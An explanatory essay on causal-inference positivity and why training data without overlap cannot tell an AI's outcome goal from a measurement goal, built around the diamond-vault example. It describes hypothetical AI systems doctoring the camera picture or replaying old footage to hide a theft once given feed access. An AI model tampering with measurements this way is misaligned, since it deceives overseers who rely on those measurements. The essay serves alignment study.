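# Positivity failure and why training data cannot separate outcome goals from measurement goals

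## Outcomes, measurements and the positivity condition

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies what would have happened under different circumstances, such as whether a group of patients would have lived longer on another drug. One of the conditions it depends on is positivity, also known as overlap, which requires every combination of circumstances under comparison to have a probability above zero in the process that generates the data. If patients over eighty can never receive a drug, no set of records, however large, can show how it affects them.

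The condition matters for machine learning because designers can rarely train a system directly on the **outcome** they care about, written o. They train it on a **measurement**, written m, such as a camera image, a test score or a rater's approval. In most training data the two go together, so a system that does well may have learned to bring about either one. Whether the data is enough to distinguish these possibilities depends on overlap.

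### A vault, a diamond and a camera

The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system controls a vault full of sensors and actuators, and its job is to protect a diamond. Humans watch the room through a camera. Many of the system's plans are too complicated for them to follow, so they judge a plan by the picture they expect it to produce. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake, or tampers with the camera, can produce exactly the same picture as a plan that stops the thief.

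Two yes-or-no facts capture the difficulty. Let o = 1 if the diamond is in the vault and m = 1 if the camera shows a diamond, which gives four possible states. A *utility function* assigns each state a number, higher for better, and is the usual way to write down a goal. The *training distribution* is the probability of each state among the training examples. Suppose it looks like this (the percentages are invented for illustration):

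| | Camera shows a diamond (m = 1) | Camera shows no diamond (m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| **Diamond in the vault (o = 1)** | 60% | 0% |
| **Diamond gone (o = 0)** | 0% | 40% |

In the lower-left cell, a doctored picture hides the theft of the diamond. In the upper-right cell, the mismatch is harmless because the diamond is safe and only the camera is broken. Neither case occurs in training. This is a stricter assumption than in the original story, where Christiano and colleagues allow the training set to include some crude tampering that the human evaluators detect.

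An *estimator* is any rule that takes data and returns a hypothesis. A sample average is an estimator, and so is a training procedure, which takes examples and returns a trained network. *What can be estimated?* (Maclaren and Nicholson, 2019) defines an estimator more abstractly, as a function from a whole probability distribution over the observable data to a model of how those data arose. This definition is useful because it sets aside sample size. Even when the estimator receives the exact percentages in the table, the equivalent of endless training examples, the two mismatched cells are still empty.

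### What causal inference tries to estimate

In their widely used textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) use heart transplants as an example. Let A = 1 if a patient receives a transplant and A = 0 if not, and let Y = 1 if the patient dies within five years. (Textbooks call Y "the outcome", but here it is "the response", because "outcome" is reserved for the diamond.) Each patient has two potential responses, Y¹ with the transplant and Y⁰ without it, and only one of them is ever observed. Researchers usually want to estimate the average causal effect, E[Y¹] − E[Y⁰], where E is the average over the population.

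Since half of the potential responses are missing, data alone do not settle the effect. Three conditions bridge the gap.

*Consistency* means that the response of a patient who received treatment a is that patient's Yᵃ. It fails when the treatment is vague. Hernán and Robins imagine a man who gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. He has a fatal heart attack at 49 if he gains the weight by exercising less, but reaches 50 without one if he gains it by eating more. His response to "gaining 20 kilograms" is therefore not well defined.

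*Exchangeability* means that the treated and the untreated would have had the same average outcome if they had received the same treatment. It fails if doctors give the scarce hearts to the sickest patients. Analysts usually respond by comparing patients within groups that share the same measured covariates L, such as whether a patient is in critical condition. Nobody can verify that L is enough. If doctors prefer non-smokers and no one recorded who smoked, the comparison within each group is still biased.

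*Positivity* means that Pr(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every treatment a under comparison and every value l that occurs in the population. It fails if doctors transplant a heart into every critical patient, because the probability of not receiving a transplant is then zero for those patients. Positivity is required only for the covariates needed for exchangeability, so researchers don't have to check that both groups include blue-eyed patients. It also has to hold only in the population being studied, so if a study is restricted to critical patients, it doesn't have to hold for anyone else.

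### Where the formula breaks

With the three conditions in hand, the average of a potential response turns into something computable. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, set out the derivation with the assumption behind each step. In the notation above, with Σ for a sum over all values l:

1. E[Yᵃ] = Σ E[Yᵃ | L = l] · Pr(L = l), because an overall average is a weighted average of group averages.
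2. E[Yᵃ] = Σ E[Yᵃ | A = a, L = l] · Pr(L = l), by exchangeability and positivity.
3. E[Yᵃ] = Σ E[Y | A = a, L = l] · Pr(L = l), by consistency.

Everything in the last line is observable. A small data set from Hernán and Robins illustrates the formula. Of twenty patients, eight are not critical and twelve are. Among the non-critical, one of four dies with a heart transplant and one of four without. Among the critical, six of nine die with a transplant and two of three without. The raw comparison makes the operation look harmful, since 7 of 13 treated patients die (54%) against 3 of 7 untreated ones (43%). The formula corrects for critical patients being more likely to get a transplant. It gives the same risk of death with and without a transplant, 0.4 × 1/4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.5, so the effect is zero.

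Now suppose that the doctors had transplanted all twelve critical patients. The term E[Y | A = 0, L = critical] becomes an average over nobody, zero divided by zero, so the step from line 1 to line 2 fails. The term in line 1, E[Y⁰ | L = critical], is the risk these patients would have run without surgery, which is still a well-defined fact about the world. Line 2 replaces it with the risk among critical patients who had no surgery, and there are none. The missing risk could be anything between 0 and 1, so E[Y⁰] could be anything from 0.1 to 0.7.

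Algebra shows the same thing. Proofs in this field often cancel a common factor, going from P₁ · Q = P₂ · Q to P₁ = P₂. *On Identifiability of Conditional Causal Effects* (2023) points out that this step needs Q > 0. If Q = 0, both sides are zero whatever P₁ and P₂ are.

Some estimators still return a number when positivity fails. Inverse probability weighting, a standard method, weights each patient by one over the probability of the treatment that patient received. Hernán and Robins show that one common form of the weighted average stays well defined without positivity, because nobody in the data received a treatment of probability zero, but its result is wrong. In the altered transplant example, if two thirds of the critical patients still die, the method gives a risk of death of 0.5 with the transplant and 0.1 without it. The operation has no effect, but it appears to raise the risk of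 death by 40 percentage points because the critical patients are missing from the no-transplant group and enter its sum as if none of them had died.

### Empty by necessity or by chance

A cell can be empty for two reasons. In a **structural failure of positivity**, the combination cannot occur. Zhu, Mitra and Roy (2021), in *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors*, give the example of a treatment that doctors must withhold from certain patients because of age or other illnesses. The cell stays empty however large the sample grows. In a **practical failure of positivity**, the combination can occur but is missing or scarce in the sample. Their example is a study in which, by chance, no man between 35 and 45 received the drug. Zivich and colleagues call the two kinds deterministic and stochastic. They note that a combination that cannot occur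 in the population must be missing from every sample, but one missing from a sample may well occur in the population.

The boundary is a bit blurry in practice. Patients with a penicillin allergy should never receive penicillin, but hospitals make mistakes, so the probability that they receive it is above zero. Zivich and colleagues still count this as structural, and their formal condition requires a probability of at least some small ε, which has to be chosen using knowledge of the subject. *Feasible Dose–Response Curves for Continuous Treatments Under Positivity Violations* (Bao and Schomaker, 2025) studies the blood concentration of an HIV drug in children in Zambia and Uganda, where some combinations of metabolism and concentration look impossible and others only rare. Children who break the drug down slowly may be unable to reach very low concentrations at any acceptable dose, while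 those who break it down quickly seldom reach high ones.

Structural and practical failures cause different problems. A quantity is **identifiable** if the distribution of the data, together with the stated assumptions, determines it uniquely. Structural failure breaks identifiability, as the range from 0.1 to 0.7 shows. Practical failure leaves the quantity identifiable but undermines its **estimability**, the possibility of getting close to the answer from actual data. Identifiability guarantees only that the answer is unique. For a quantity to be estimable, Maclaren and Nicholson also require that the answer exist and be stable, meaning that a slight change in the distribution of the data does not change it greatly.

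This gap can exist even when positivity holds everywhere. Aronow, Robins and colleagues (2021), in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are*, consider a study with a continuous covariate, such as exact age, where all three conditions hold. The effect is identifiable, but without further assumptions no sample size is large enough to guarantee an accurate estimate in every population those conditions allow. They simulated a population in which the chance of treatment jumps between 10% and 90% from one narrow band of the covariate to the next, and the chance of the response jumps with it. There were a hundred bands for every person sampled, so two people rarely shared a band and the data did not show the pattern. Estimators that did not use the true treatment probabilities did badly. A randomised trial avoids this problem because the experimenter sets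 those probabilities and so knows them.

Can an analyst tell structural from practical failure by looking at the data? Zivich and colleagues built an example to show that the answer is no. It has 246 people, in four groups defined by two covariates, V and W:

| Group | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| V = 1, W = 1 | 17 | 50 |
| V = 1, W = 0 | 38 | 26 |
| V = 0, W = 1 | 75 | 25 |
| V = 0, W = 0 | 15 | 0 |

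The last group has fifteen treated people and no untreated ones. Zivich and colleagues describe two populations that could have produced these counts. In one, people with V = 0 and W = 0 cannot go untreated. In the other, 1% of them go untreated, but the sample happened to include none. Zivich and colleagues call the second case unlucky, but at that rate a group of fifteen would contain no untreated person 86% of the time (0.99^15). An analyst should therefore expect a zero from either population, and seeing one gives almost no evidence about which is real. Telling them apart requires knowing how people came to be treated.

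A flexible estimator does not solve this problem either. Zivich and colleagues consider using a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to estimate the treatment probabilities in this table. If every branch of a tree must end in at least ten people, the forest gives usable probabilities for the group with the empty cell, but if the minimum is five, it can lead to a division by zero. The data on the fifteen people are the same in both cases, so whether the gap gets filled depends on the minimum the analyst chose.

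This also limits the common claim that positivity is the only one of the three conditions researchers can check directly. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study of churchgoing and well-being, makes this claim. Hernán and Robins say, more carefully, that researchers can sometimes verify positivity. Researchers can confirm it by finding people in every cell, but if a cell is empty, they can't tell from that alone whether it had to be.

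The vault example has the same ambiguity when someone has to work from records. The zeros in its table are probabilities, so the failure there is structural by stipulation. A designer with a log of ten thousand training examples would have only counts. If none of the examples had a mismatch between the diamond and the picture, the designer would need to know how they were produced to tell whether the failure was structural, and in particular whether the system running the vault at the time could have tampered with the camera.

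Two utility functions fit the data in the table equally well. One assigns 1 to every state in which the diamond is in the vault, and the other assigns 1 to every state in which the camera shows a diamond. Each assigns 0 to all other states. Both give 1 on the same 60% of the training examples and 0 on the other 40%. They disagree only when the diamond has been stolen and the picture doctored, or when the diamond is safe but the camera is broken, and neither case appears in the training data.

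## What overlap means for a learned goal

A training run has the same parts as the transplant study. The state of the vault sets two factors at once, the outcome o and the measurement m, and the response is the label or reward the state receives. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, describe language model training this way, with the texts a human rater reads as the treatment and the rater's preference as the response.

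The two utility functions that fit the vault's data use the same scoring function f, with f(1) = 1 and f(0) = 0. The **outcome goal** is u_O(o, m) = f(o), and the **measurement goal** is u_M(o, m) = f(m). If u_O is correct, doctoring the picture while leaving the diamond alone doesn't change the label, whereas if u_M is correct, stealing the diamond while leaving the picture alone doesn't change it.

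The **divergence set**, D, contains the states in which f(o) ≠ f(m). In the vault, these are the two mismatched cells. A state can be measured inaccurately and still lie outside D. If the camera shows the diamond ten centimetres to the left of where it lies, both goals still assign 1. The **overlap rate**, α, is the probability that a training example lies in D. In the vault's table α = 0, so no estimator can separate the two goals.

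Examples in D help only if their labels are right. A **reliable label** depends on the outcome even where the measurement is wrong. For example, a guard can provide one by opening the vault and looking. We assume for now that every label is reliable.

### How many cells the data must fill

Full positivity would require data in all four cells of the table, but telling u_O from u_M takes only one of the two mismatched cells, since the goals disagree in both. Fixing an arbitrary utility function is harder. If utilities can only be 0 or 1, there are sixteen functions on four cells. The matched cells determine two of the values, which leaves four candidates:

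| Utility function | Theft with a doctored picture (o = 0, m = 1) | Diamond safe, camera broken (o = 1, m = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| u_O | 0 | 1 |
| u_M | 1 | 0 |
| Diamond present *and* shown | 0 | 0 |
| Diamond present *or* shown | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the camera is broken in 1% of the training examples and nobody ever doctors a picture. The reliable label for a broken camera is 1, which rules out u_M and the "and" function. The "or" function survives, and it assigns 1 to a theft with a doctored picture. So the designer has ruled out the measurement goal but not the behaviour that made it worrying. If the 1% had instead been thefts with doctored pictures, the label 0 would have ruled out u_M and "or". The "and" function would have survived, and it treats a broken camera as badly as a theft, which is wasteful but much less dangerous.

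Causal inference has the same gap between narrow and broad questions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* that estimating a treatment's effect on the people who received it needs only one-sided overlap, meaning those people must have had some chance of going untreated. Estimating the average effect over everybody needs overlap on both sides. They add that if the effect is the same for everyone, overlap in part of the population is enough, because the analyst can carry the result over to the rest. In the vault, this would mean that showing a diamond adds the same amount to the utility whether or not the diamond is there. That assumption rules out both "and" and "or", so under it a single mismatched cell would settle the whole function.

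### Raw states, trajectories and latent features

The four cells are a coarse summary of the vault. The raw state includes every pixel of the picture and every reading from the other sensors, and there is no realistic chance of overlap at that level. For language models, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar write the overlap condition for raw data as 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for every prompt x and every pair of responses y and y′. Raters will see only a tiny fraction of these combinations, often once each.

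Raw data can also determine the treatment. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, ask how an email's politeness affects how quickly it gets a reply. An analyst might want to adjust for the whole text, since topic and writing level could affect both politeness and reply time. But the text fixes the tone, so the probability of politeness given the text is either 0 or 1. A model can then predict reply time from the text alone, without using the treatment variable.

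D'Amour and colleagues show that *strict overlap* becomes harder to satisfy as the number of covariates, p, grows. Strict overlap requires every unit to have a probability of treatment between η and 1 − η, for some fixed η above zero. If η = 0.1, half the units are treated, and the covariates are uncorrelated with variance one, then the difference between the treated and untreated means, averaged over the covariates, can be at most about 2.67/√p standard deviations. This is 0.27 for a hundred covariates and 0.027 for ten thousand, so the two groups have to be almost identical on average. Strong correlations, such as those between neighbouring pixels, loosen the bound. Strict overlap also means that no classifier can predict from the covariates who received the treatment with an accuracy above 1 − η. A vault with a weight sensor under the diamond would violate strict overlap, because the remaining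 readings would nearly always reveal whether the diamond was there.

A second option is to require overlap in *trajectories*, the full sequences of states and actions in a run. Trajectories matter because people often judge a run as a whole. Suppose the two steps of a hidden theft are replaying old footage on the camera's feed and letting the diamond go. Half of the training runs contain a replay without a theft, and the other half contain a theft in plain view. Each step occurs in the data, but no run contains both.

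Reinforcement learning theory measures such gaps with a *concentrability coefficient*, the largest ratio between how often a target policy (a rule for choosing actions) does something and how often the data contain it. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) proves that a coefficient of C for single steps can become C^H for whole trajectories of H steps. For example, if the data come from a coin flip between two actions at each of twenty steps, and the target policy always takes the same action, the ratio is 2 at each step but about a million for the whole trajectory. The paper also proves that step-level coverage is not enough in general for learning from comparisons between trajectories, even when the true reward is a sum over steps.

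*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) reaches a more favourable result under different assumptions. Zhan and colleagues let the two trajectories in a comparison come from different distributions and require coverage from only one. Ren and Xie draw both from a single policy whose actions depend only on the current state. With this sampling, step-level coverage is enough if the reward is a sum over steps, and the number of trajectories needed grows roughly as H⁴C/ε², where ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy.

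Protecting a diamond doesn't fit this sum, because losing it on one night means failure, however many nights it was safe. For rewards that require every step to succeed, Ren and Xie construct cases in which the step-level coefficient is at most 2 and the environment is deterministic, yet the number of trajectories needed doubles with each extra step. With thirty steps, their bound implies that it takes at least 2²⁸ trajectories, or about 268 million, to learn a policy whose chance of success is within 1/8 of the best policy's. Estimability fails in these cases even though the data cover every step.

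Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a third level, the features that matter to the rater. They assume that a function g turns each prompt and response into a short list of *latent features*. Some describe the prompt alone, such as its topic (zˣ). Others describe the response in light of the prompt, such as its correctness or length (zᵀ for one response and z′ᵀ for the other). Two conditions then replace overlap in the raw texts:

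- **Latent sufficiency** means that the reward depends on the texts only through these features.
- **Latent positivity** means that every combination of values has a probability strictly between 0 and 1: 0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ) < 1.

Let L(x; y, y′) be the preference a rater would express between responses y and y′ to prompt x. Proposition 2 of the paper is

E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z′ᵀ = z′ᵀ].

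The left side is the average preference for texts that may never have appeared in the data, and the right side is the average label for texts in the data with the same features. The proof first uses latent sufficiency to replace the preference between the texts with the preference between their features, apart from independent noise. It then follows the transplant derivation, using consistency and exchangeability (called unconfoundedness in the paper) but replacing ordinary positivity with latent positivity.

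Applied to the vault, with o and m as the features, this greatly reduces the data needed, from every possible image to every combination of o and m (or every pair of combinations, if raters compare two plans). But the data still contain no cases where o and m disagree. In the email study, overlap only appears to fail. Gui and Veitch discard the parts of the text that reveal only the tone, and what remains, such as the topic, occurs with both polite and rude emails. No such step works for the vault as long as the summary keeps both o and m. A summary without m would have overlap, but dropping m assumes that the reward doesn't depend on the picture, which is the question at issue.

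Proposition 2 also takes the function g as given. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that in practice a system has to learn g, and that the learned features must include everything that affects the reward and exclude anything merely correlated with it. When o and m always match, a single "diamond" feature predicts every label, whether the network computes it from the vault or from the picture. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that nobody can separate the effects of perfectly correlated features, and in their experiments even imperfect correlation made reward models less accurate on new combinations of features. Their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and they suggest that weaker conditions might be enough with data from several environments.

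### Coverage of what the deployed system will do

Overlap requires the training data to cover the states that the deployed system will reach, not every conceivable state. Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026) similarly define positivity relative to a policy in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*. Their policies change each person's existing treatment by a rule, such as cutting everyone's exposure to pesticides by 20%. Positivity holds if the rule never produces a treatment that is impossible in the observed data for people with the same covariates.

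Positivity applies to combinations of treatments. In the pesticide data of Koo and colleagues, five of the seven classes of pesticide have a correlation above 0.8 with another class. A policy that changes only one exposure can therefore easily produce mixtures that nobody in the data experienced, even if each exposure is ordinary on its own. Tampering with a camera similarly changes m without changing o, which produces a combination of the two that does not appear in the data.

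Let β be the probability that the deployed policy ends up in D. The two goals agree outside D and differ by 1 inside it, so their expected values under that policy differ by at most β. If β = 0, having learned the wrong goal does no harm. The policy's concentrability coefficient is at least β/α, so a policy that reaches D half the time, trained on data with α = 0.001, has a coefficient of at least 500. If α = 0 and β > 0, the coefficient is infinite. In that case, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), no algorithm using the existing data can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected them.

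β depends on the goal the system has learned, so a designer can't treat it as a fixed property of the environment. A policy that optimises the measurement avoids broken cameras, but it has an incentive to enter the other half of D if doctoring a picture is easier than stopping a thief. The policy can therefore make a state that was absent from training common in deployment.

New capabilities can have the same effect. Suppose that the system has two plans during training, locking the doors or leaving them open, and no access to the video feed. After training, engineers let it write to the feed so that it can compress old recordings. This makes a third plan possible (the numbers are again invented):

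| Plan | Diamond in the vault | Camera shows a diamond | Probability of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the doors | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Leave the doors open | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Leave the doors open and replay old footage | 20% | 100% | 80% |

Before the change, both goals favour locking the doors, so a system with u_M behaves exactly like one with u_O, and neither reaches D. After the change, a system with u_O still locks the doors, but one with u_M replays old footage, and β rises from 0 to 0.8. (The system with u_M could also lock the doors, but this would not improve the picture, so it leaves them unlocked if locking has even a slight disadvantage.) The training data and the learned utility have not changed. A structural zero in the training data reflects what the system could do at the time, so a judgement that part of D is unreachable needs rechecking whenever the system gains a new ability.

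Pessimistic planning is one way to keep a policy within the data. Zhan and colleagues give an algorithm that collects all the reward functions that fit the observed preferences about as well as the best-fitting one, then picks the policy with the highest worst-case reward relative to a reference, such as the behaviour in the data. In the vault, the collection would include both u_O and u_M. With locked doors as the reference, replaying footage scores +0.4 under u_M but −0.4 under u_O, while locking the doors scores 0 under both, so the algorithm picks locking the doors. The data need to cover only the policy that the algorithm has to match. But Zhan and colleagues note that the planning step is computationally hard in general. The algorithm also protects the diamond only if the system plans against the whole collection, which a network that has simply learned u_M does not do.

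### Confounding and noisy measurement

Failed overlap is distinct from confounding and noisy measurement, though it is easily mistaken for them. In the original vault, every label is correct and every recorded state is accurate, but the data contain no cases where the outcome and the measurement disagree. The remedy is to create such cases deliberately or to add assumptions.

Confounding can occur even when all four cells contain runs. Suppose two people label the runs. The day rater opens the vault and approves a run only if the diamond is there, while the night rater approves everything. Tampering happens mostly at night, so the night rater labels 90% of the thefts with a doctored picture but only 10% of the thefts in plain view. The approval rates for these two kinds of theft are therefore 90% and 10%, which suggests that the picture affects approval, even though neither rater uses it.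 More data would only make these misleading rates more precise. Comparing runs labelled by the same person removes the difference, because the day rater approves none of the thefts and the night rater approves all of them.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar risk for language models. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers, so expertise affects both the texts and the ratings. Recording who the rater is helps, but overlap must then hold for each kind of rater separately. If the night rater had labelled every doctored picture, the day rater's share would contain no doctored pictures to compare with the undoctored ones. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), adding covariates usually makes unconfoundedness more plausible but overlap less plausible.

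Noise in the measurement can create overlap. Suppose the camera fails at random in 5% of runs, showing a diamond that isn't there or missing one that is. If the diamond is present in 60% of runs, then in 3% of all runs it is safe but the picture shows it missing, and in 2% it has been stolen but the picture shows it in place. So α = 0.05, and reliable labels can be used to distinguish u_O from u_M. The designer would have been worse off in this respect with a camera that never failed in training, although random faults may not resemble deliberate tampering.

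Noise in the record of the outcome has the opposite effect. Gui and Veitch need a separate condition to rule out this kind of problem, which is that the reader perceives the tone the writer intended. Suppose the camera is perfect and the labels are right, but a clerk who logs whether the diamond is there makes a random mistake in 5% of entries. The log then contains mismatches between the diamond and the camera that never happened. In 3% of runs, it lists the diamond as gone while the camera shows it, and the label is 1 because the diamond is there. In another 2%, it lists the diamond as present while the camera shows none, and the label is 0. An analyst who trusts the log would conclude that overlap holds and that every mismatch supports u_M.

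## Why no estimator separates the two goals without overlap

When no training example lies in the divergence set D, more data cannot help a training procedure choose between u_O and u_M. The proof takes a few lines and rests on three premises:

1. The overlap rate α is zero.
2. The correct utility function affects the data only through the labels, and each label depends on the state only through that state's utility.
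3. Both u_O and u_M belong to the hypothesis class, the set of goals that the estimator can return.

The premise about labels holds even if the labels are noisy. If the guard who opens the vault enters the wrong number 10% of the time, the error rate is the same whichever goal is correct. The premise fails if the guard adds a note such as "the diamond is on its stand". A guard who cared about the picture would have written a different note, so the note favours u_O even in a state to which both goals assign 1. The premise about the hypothesis class fails if the designer allows only functions of o, which excludes the measurement goal by assumption. This is rarely an option in practice, because the network receives sensor readings, not the outcome.

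### The two-hypothesis proof

Let q(s) be the probability that a training example is in state s, and let ℓ(y | v) be the probability that a state with utility v receives the label y. If u is the correct utility function, the probability of drawing state s with label y is q(s) · ℓ(y | u(s)). The proof compares this probability for u_O and u_M:

1. If q(s) > 0, then s lies outside D, because α = 0. So u_O(s) = u_M(s), and the label probabilities are equal too.
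2. If q(s) = 0, the product is zero for both goals.
3. Every example therefore has the same probability under both goals, and so does every data set of n independent examples.
4. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Here it is zero for every n.
5. An estimator has only the data to go on, plus perhaps some random numbers of its own, so it returns u_M with the same probability r whichever goal is correct. If u_O is correct, its chance of error is at least r. If u_M is correct, its chance of error is at least 1 − r. The larger of these is at least 1/2.

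The examples don't have to be independent. A system that explores may choose each state based on earlier states and labels, and the two distributions still coincide as long as it never enters D.

Without a further assumption, no training procedure is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, which has an error of exactly 1/2 whether u_O or u_M is correct. A trained network may still be wrong more or less than half the time, because the lower bound of 1/2 applies only to the worst-case error. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns u_O is never wrong if u_O is correct and always wrong if u_M is.

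Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents*, prove a more general bound that also covers tests on individual questions. Let ρ be the share of test questions that two hypotheses answer differently, and let T be the total variation distance between the data they produce. Then the worst-case error is at least

(ρ/2) · (1 − T).

Suppose a test asks for the utility of a state and draws each of the vault's four cells equally often. The two goals disagree on half of the questions, so with T = 0 no estimator can guarantee an error below 1/4. If the test states come from the training distribution, however, ρ = 0 and the bound disappears. A network that has learned u_M can then score perfectly on held-out data, the usual check for whether a model has learned its task. (Once α is above zero, T grows with the sample and the bound weakens.)

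### Posterior odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds between two hypotheses after seeing the data are the odds beforehand multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. For u_O and u_M this ratio is always 1, so no amount of data changes the odds between them.

This can be easy to miss when the data rule out other hypotheses. Suppose a designer gives u_O a prior probability of 45%, u_M 5%, and a utility for locked doors the remaining 50%. Some training runs end with a thief getting past locked doors, and the label 0 on those runs rules out the utility for locked doors. The probabilities of u_O and u_M both double, to 90% and 10%, so the odds between them are still 9 to 1, even though the rise to 90% looks like strong evidence for u_O.

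Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, prove the same result for two models of an environment and verify it in Lean, a proof-checking program. They treat the reward as part of what an agent observes, so their theorem also covers two accounts of where the reward comes from. In one of their examples, a freight planner avoids a shipping lane for one period after each late delivery on it. The records include many late deliveries on the lane but no shipment sent on it just after one. No number of such records can show whether lateness carries over to the next period, although a single shipment sent right after a late delivery would test it.

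Murjani and Patel also prove a converse. Two models are indistinguishable under a policy exactly when the policy has probability zero of reaching a situation where the models disagree and taking the action that exposes the disagreement. So for a given pair of hypotheses, missing overlap is the only thing that prevents the data from changing the odds between them. Murjani and Patel use this condition to build an algorithm that either proves the policy's data cannot separate two models or identifies the missing experiment.

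However, a designer has to write down both models before checking them. A designer who has never thought of u_M has no pair to check, and cannot detect the problem from the training run, because frozen odds look the same as slow learning within a single run.

### Designers, agents and observers

The proof applies to three kinds of inference that are easy to run together. They use different data and have different unknowns:

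| Who is making the inference | Data | Unknown | When u_O and u_M tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A designer fitting a reward model | States with labels | The utility behind the labels | No labelled state lies in D |
| An agent working out what its reward is about | Its own observations, actions and rewards | The fact that determines the reward | Its policy never enters D |
| An observer studying a trained system | The system's choices | The goal the system has learned | Both goals lead to the same choices |

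The proof applies to the designer unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) analyses what unlimited feedback would determine about the reward. It considers a rater who compares complete runs and makes fewer mistakes the more the runs differ in value. Even unlimited comparisons leave the reward open to potential shaping, a harmless reshuffling of reward between steps, and to a mask of unreachable transitions, which means that the reward for any step no run can reach may take any value. If nothing in the training environment can lead to D, the mask covers all of D, and the comparisons do not determine the reward there. The theorem also assumes that raters eventually see every run the environment allows. A real designer's data omit many possible runs, so they leave more of the reward undetermined.

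An agent differs from a designer because its own actions determine α. Murjani and Patel use a small maze to show that visiting many states is not enough to tell two models apart. The agent can wait or run. In one model, the maze stores the agent's first observation, "left" or "right", and shows it again when the agent runs. In the other, running shows left or right at random. While the agent waits, both models produce the same random observations. An agent that always waits reaches each of the two memory states with probability 1/2, but the odds it assigns to the two models never change. Seeing "left" while waiting and then "right" after running would immediately rule out the model with memory, because this has probability zero in that model and 1/4 in the other.

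An agent in the vault that has access to the video feed but has never used it is in a similar position. It could replay old footage during a theft and see whether it still gets the reward. So u_O and u_M stay tied only as long as the agent's policy keeps it out of D.

The observer has only behaviour, with no labels. Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the observer's version of the proof, showing that if two rewards lead to the same optimal policy and the same distribution of trajectories, no estimator can distinguish them from behaviour alone. According to *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), behaviour determines the reward except for potential shaping and any change on sets that the policy visits with probability zero. That theorem concerns systems that keep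 some randomness in their choices, so the sets they never visit are roughly those they cannot reach.

In the vault, locking the doors served both goals until the system gained access to the video feed, so an observer could have watched the system for years before then without learning which goal it had.

A designer could use reliable labels in D to determine that the correct utility is u_O, but an observer could not use them to determine whether a network trained earlier, without those labels, had learned u_O or u_M.

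### Experimental unidentifiability

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the observer's problem into two parts. The superficial part is *representational unidentifiability*, which occurs when two rewards are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning that they lead to the same optimal policies in every possible environment. The rewards R and a · R + c are equivalent in this sense for any positive number a and any constant c. An observer can never choose between equivalent rewards but doesn't need to, just as it makes no difference whether a price is in dollars or cents. The real part is *experimental unidentifiability*, which occurs when two rewards are not equivalent but both explain the behaviour in the environments observed so far.

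Amin and Singh give the example of an agent in a grid with walls. From every starting square, it takes a shortest path to a square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit every move the agent makes, but they predict different behaviour if the walls are moved so that y is no longer on the way. Amin and Singh propose observing the agent in several well-chosen environments.

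The vault's two goals are experimentally unidentifiable. Some changes to a utility leave the best policy the same in every environment that discounts future rewards at the same rate. These include multiplying the utility by ten, adding a constant, and potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing how runs from the same start compare. Swapping u_O for u_M, however, is guaranteed to leave the best policy the same only while D is out of reach.

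### What happens when the environment changes

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask how wrong an inferred reward can be when someone learns it in one environment and uses it in another. Suppose an action can lead to several next states. Write τ₁ for the list of their probabilities in training, τ₂ for the list in deployment, and R for the list of true rewards. The average reward in training is then τ₁ · R, each probability multiplied by its reward and the products added up. Skalse and Abate prove that if τ₁ and τ₂ differ at all, then for any number r there is another list of rewards R′ with

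τ₁ · R′ = τ₁ · R and τ₂ · R′ = r.

Two different lists of probabilities are never multiples of each other, so the two equations always have a solution. An optimal system's behaviour depends on the reward only through such averages, so R and R′ produce the same behaviour in training. But R′ can give the action any average reward in deployment.

Suppose that in past runs with the vault doors left open, the diamond was safe and visible on camera 20% of the time, and the other 80% of the time it was gone and the camera showed an empty room. Then thieves learn to loop the camera's footage, so in that 80% of runs the diamond is now gone but still appears on camera. Take a reward that equals u_O except that it assigns some number x to a theft with looped footage. Its average in training is 0.2 for every x, because no such thefts happened there, but its average in deployment is 0.2 + 0.8x. Setting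 x = 0 gives u_O, with a deployment average of 0.2, and setting x = 1 gives u_M, with a deployment average of 1. The measurement goal is therefore one of infinitely many rewards that fit the old behaviour.

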